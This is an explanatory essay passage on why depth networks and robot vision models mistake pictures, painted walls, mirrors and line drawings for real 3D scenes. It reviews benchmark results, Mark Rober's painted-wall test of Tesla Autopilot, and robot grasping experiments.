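A depth network estimates how far away each point in an image is. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) presents MonoTrap, a test set designed to fool depth networks that work from one image. Its 26 scenes contain flat surfaces with patterns that look like a hole in a wall or floor, or like a transparent panel with things behind it. The researchers photographed each scene with a pair of cameras and measured the true distances with a lidar, which uses laser light.

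In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger dataset for training and testing. Its 617 real test images, from 72 scenes, show paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, and videos playing on screens. The team also used paired cameras and a lidar.

The table gives average errors as a percentage of the true distance. A network that estimates 3 metres for a wall 2 metres away is off by 50 percent.

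| Network | Images used | Error on MonoTrap | Error on Yao's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One | 53% (28%) | 14% |
| Depth Pro | One | 48% (21%) | 9% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | – | 25% |
| VGGT | Several views | – | 13% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two, matched point by point | 5% | 4% |

The single-image networks were tested with some help from the true distances. Depth Anything V2 gives only relative depth, so Bartolomei and colleagues stretched and shifted its output to fit those distances as closely as possible. If a network reports a hole that isn't there, the error distorts the fit for the rest of the scene as well. The figures in brackets come from a fit that ignores the points that disagree most. About half of the headline error therefore came from the fitting, but the rest is still at least four times the error with stereo. Depth Pro's 9 percent error on Yao's images was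 also measured after a correction of this kind, and without it the error was 28 percent.

These results favour the view that the early robots measured too little, but a second image removes the error only if the system uses it to measure. DUSt3R and VGGT can compare several views, yet on Yao's images they did no better than the best single-image network. Yao and colleagues think these networks relied more on what they had learned about how single images usually look than on the comparison between views.

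### Teaching a network about pictures

Training depth networks on more of the world was not enough to teach them to recognise pictures. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of pavement drawings, murals and large advertisements, and marked the painted areas by hand. They scored each network on how sharply its estimated depth bent inside those areas, using the same kind of second difference that Griffith had applied to brightness. A flat surface should score close to zero. A retouched scene without the illusion scored about 54, while the existing networks scored between about 460 and 2,080 on the painted areas.

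Larger and newer networks were not reliably better. The small version of the original Depth Anything scored 460 and the large version 495, while the large version of its successor scored 995. Part of the successor's higher score may come from its crisper depth maps, since the score penalises sharp bends.

The surroundings did affect the result in one street scene. Depth Anything V2 predicted that a patterned stretch of road was flat when it was given the whole photograph, but it predicted obstacles that weren't there when the image was cropped to the pattern. Adults also rely on a picture's surroundings, and Gregory's glowing figures looked solid once he had removed those surroundings.

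Nguyen and colleagues then retrained Depth Anything V2. They added about 4 million adjustable numbers, roughly one percent of the network's size, and trained only these, in a single pass through 421 scenes mixed with ordinary street photographs. The score fell from 995 to 59. The retrained network also did well on Yao's images, which were not used in the training. Its average error there was 3 percent from one image, compared with RAFT-Stereo's 4 percent from two, although large errors were still about twice as common as with stereo.

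This is the best evidence for the MIT view that early robot vision lacked knowledge. It also limits how many errors can be blamed on the ambiguity of a single image. A picture that exactly matched the real scene would still fool any network that had only the image to use. But most murals and posters don't match exactly, and a network can learn to use the evidence that they are pictures.

A network can also learn to treat too much as flat. When the researchers retrained the whole image-reading part without safeguards, the illusion score dropped to 28. But the network then picked the nearer of two points only 59 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the carefully retrained version and 50 percent for guessing. Its illusion score had fallen because it had lost most of its ability to judge depth. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not yet tested the careful version on real potholes,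 kerbs or speed bumps, which a car's vision system must not mistake for paint.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos, tested whether a car would stop for a foam wall placed across a road and painted to look like the road continuing. According to ZME Science, a Tesla Model Y drove at the wall at 40 miles per hour using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. The car went through the wall, while a second vehicle with lidar stopped in time.

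A drawn block makes a system report an object that isn't there, whereas the painted road hid a real one. In both cases the system makes the same mistake of responding to what the picture shows and missing the surface it is drawn or painted on.

The Car Guide's *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reports that the lidar car, a Lexus, avoided a collision in all six of Rober's tests. The Tesla coped with blinding lights but not with fog or heavy rain. Fog and rain are ordinary variation in driving conditions, so those two failures don't show whether the Tesla mistakes pictures for real objects.

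Sportskeeda quotes a critic of the video who objected that Rober had never switched on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. The objection is fair, and it limits the test's findings to Autopilot. Other critics called the test fake or accused Rober of hiding ties to a lidar company. NDTV reports that Rober replied by posting raw footage. He said he didn't know why Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the impact, and that his feet weren't on either pedal.

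The disengagement matters less than it seems. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second, 17 frames last a little over half a second, in which a car at 40 miles per hour covers about 10 metres. The car needs roughly 20 metres to stop from that speed, even with hard braking, so Autopilot would have been on until well after it was too late to stop before the wall. At a higher frame rate, it would have disengaged even later.

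A moving car can compare successive images, even if it has only cameras. If the wall is 40 metres away and the car drives 10 metres towards it, everything painted on the wall grows in the image by a third (40/30 ≈ 1.33). A real stretch of road 200 metres away would grow by only about 5 percent. Autopilot therefore had evidence that the road was painted, but we can't tell from the crash whether it failed to compare the images or compared them badly.

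The two cars differed in their software as well as their sensors, so the result is weaker evidence for lidar than a test of one car with its lidar switched on and off would be. One filmed run also can't show how often Autopilot would make the mistake. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes the event as a hazard, something that could plausibly lead to harm, because the wall was a test object and nobody was hurt.

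### A photograph on the conveyor belt

The closest recorded parallel to a robot reaching for a drawing of a block is an experiment in *PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) with a two-armed robot that packed laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt into a box. The robot ran on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The researchers replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it. The screen was obvious from the side, but from the camera above the belt the photograph looked much like the real detergent.

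Two models that used only ordinary images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, tried to grasp the photograph. DexVLA tried again after each failure. PointVLA, which is DexVLA with the addition of points in space measured by a depth camera, didn't reach for the screen. Because the two systems are otherwise similar, this comparison isolates the effect of the measurement better than Rober's does. Li and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the test, so their result shows that the error happens but not how often.

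The robot also had a camera on each wrist that moved with the arm. As with the painted wall, there was more evidence of flatness than the image-only models used. A failed grasp should also have been informative, as it was for the Edinburgh robot, which had a label for things it could recognise but not lift. DexVLA's loop suggests it had nothing comparable.

The way the models were trained is another possible explanation for the grasping. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test in which a single object lay on the table and the instruction sometimes named a different one, in which case the robot should have left the object alone. Over 20 attempts with each pairing of object and instruction, current models tended to grasp the object anyway. The paper attributes this to training that rewards only copying the movements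 in human demonstrations.

A model like that might reach for the screen without having recognised any detergent in the photograph. Showing it a blank screen, or a photograph of something else, would help distinguish between the two explanations. Studies of infants needed the same kind of control, since babies also pat abstract patterns and blank pages.

### Reflections

A mirror is a harder case than a photograph because a reflection passes the parallax test. When the camera moves, a reflected cup shifts exactly as a real cup behind the glass would. Bartolomei and colleagues explain that stereo networks therefore treat a mirror as a window into another room. Stereo needs learned knowledge here, so their own network combines the two. A single-image network, trained on many images of mirrors, estimates where the glass is, and the stereo part then discards matches that lie behind it. On a test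 set with many mirrors and transparent objects, this cut the share of points with a clearly wrong match from 18 to 9 percent.

In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots could still handle objects next to their reflections. Five systems attempted eight tasks in simulation, with and without mirrors, and two more controlled a real arm in four tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

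| System | Setting | No mirror | One upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | Simulation | 67.5 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | Simulation | 72.5 | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | Simulation | 60.8 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | Simulation | 66.7 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 65.0 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| π0.5 | Real arm | 77.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| FastWAM | Real arm | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

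One of the real tasks was stacking blocks. Both systems succeeded in eight of ten attempts on an ordinary table and in none on a mirrored one.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the researchers repeated some of the simulated trials with a plain panel of the same size. In 120 matched pairs of trials using two upright mirrors, Awomo-0.5 failed with the mirrors but succeeded with the panel 42 times, and the reverse happened 3 times. Bumping into the glass therefore doesn't explain most of the drop in performance.

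It is less certain that the robots were reaching for reflections. In a few trials an arm kept pressing against the mirror, and it may have been reaching for a reflected object. On the mirrored tabletop, the most common failure was a near miss. In three grasping tasks, VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it in 96 percent of attempts, which it never did on the plain table. The reflection seems to have made VPP2 less accurate at locating the real object, which is a different error from mistaking the reflection for the object.

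GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, held up much better than the specialised systems. It looks, reasons, calls a tool that moves the arm, and looks again, rather than producing movements directly from images. In another test, a T-shaped block touched the mirror so that the block and its reflection formed a single outline. Astra separated the two in all 15 attempts, often changing course after hitting the glass. VPP2 hardly moved the block when the combined outline looked like the letter Π. The Edinburgh robot also got much of its reliability from taking new pictures, and Astra's record suggests that doing so is still useful. Liu and colleagues caution that the systems had different limits on how long they could run, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

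Despite its broader knowledge, Astra lost more than a quarter of its successes on the mirrored tabletop. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They gave the models a photograph, a depth map and an outline marking the mirror. The models were moderately good at matching a reflection to its object, but even with the mirror marked, they couldn't reliably apply the geometry to work out where things really were.

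The mirror results are the strongest recent support for the critics' prediction. The simulated systems had scored near the top of a standard robot test, and most of them failed with mirrors, which are common in homes. But Astra did much better than the others, which suggests that such failures can be fixed.

### Depth from a single line drawing

Researchers still work on the problem that Roberts and Waltz studied. Cao and Lipson (2026), in *Reconstruction of a 3D wireframe from a single line drawing*, trained a network to estimate the depth of every drawn point in an engineering drawing. They generated 2.1 million training examples from about 90,000 computer-designed shapes, many with free-form curves that line labelling could not have handled.

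Their drawings have no perspective, so each has at least two equally good readings. If a corner lies a distance d in front of the object's centre in one reading, it lies d behind the centre in the other. An ordinary network, trained to give one best answer, settled on the average of the possible readings. For these two readings, the average of d and −d is 0 at every corner, so the network would have produced a flat sheet, which is the shape of the paper but not of the object it was meant to recover.

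Cao and Lipson instead used a diffusion model, which refines random noise into one definite answer and can give a different answer on each run. They counted either of the two mirrored readings as correct. The model's average error was 7.0 percent of the depth range in the drawing. The best of five attempts was off by 3.9 percent, though picking it required knowing the right answer.

They also tried Depth Anything V2 on an earlier and simpler set of drawings. Its error was 17 percent, compared with 22 percent for a baseline that used an average and 5 percent for their best network on that set. It failed even on a plain rectangular box. This result fits poorly with Hertzmann's hypothesis that any system able to understand real scenes will also understand drawings. The test is severe, because these drawings lack both perspective and shading. Still, the same network predicts deep holes in a shaded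 pavement painting, so a photograph or a painting is probably much more likely than a pencil outline to make it predict depth that isn't there.

Cao and Lipson have made large advances in reading line drawings, but their network, like Waltz's program, can't classify the lines as only ink. Its users don't want it to, because they draw an object to get a solid shape back.

### Labels

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper marked "iPod" on an apple and showed it to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. This error has little in common with the one in the story of the drawing, though people sometimes cite them together. The apple's shape and distance were not in doubt, so a second camera or a lidar would not have helped. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, in which a word printed on a product usually names the product,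 and it gave the word too much weight.

Robot models have since been built on networks that combine images and language. In the test with absent objects, these models made nearly the opposite mistake. They gave too little weight to the words in their instructions and grasped whatever was in front of them. Both mistakes come from how a network weighs language against what the camera shows, and more information about pictures or depth wouldn't correct them.

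### Ordinary variation

In 2008 Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo showed that a good test score might mean little. They built a deliberately simple model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain, with no way to handle changes in an object's position, size or angle. It matched or beat the best systems of the time on a standard test with about a hundred kinds of object. They then tested it on only two kinds, cars and planes, and varied how each one appeared. As the variation increased, its performance fell almost to the level of guessing.

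Networks have improved greatly since then, but controlled changes still expose weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained their robots to pick up bread that lay on 3 millimetres of foam, then tested them with 52 millimetres. The image-only models moved to the height from training and pushed down on the bread, while PointVLA, which used measured points, picked it up. The measurement that had protected PointVLA against the photograph also helped in this test, where nobody was trying to deceive the robots.

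*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent single-image depth networks on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes. It counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of the network's distance estimates were close to the true values. Even the best network failed on 7.7 percent of the images.

Across all the networks, 79 percent of the failures had the right shape at the wrong scale, with everything too near or too far by about the same factor. Jiang and colleagues found that correcting the scale would have fixed 98 percent of the failures, and in principle one known length in the scene is enough to correct it. Roberts had avoided the same problem by assuming that objects stood on the ground. This part of the ambiguity view has held up well, because the networks have learned a great deal about shape but often still cannot determine size.

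The networks also shared many of their failures. At least six of the 11 failed on the same images in about 7 percent of cases. These images were most common in two collections, and in one of those, most of them showed an empty table. That collection included paired recordings of the same table with and without objects. Adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. Researchers in the 1960s cleared their tables to make the problem easier, but modern networks have very little from which to judge distance when a table is bare.
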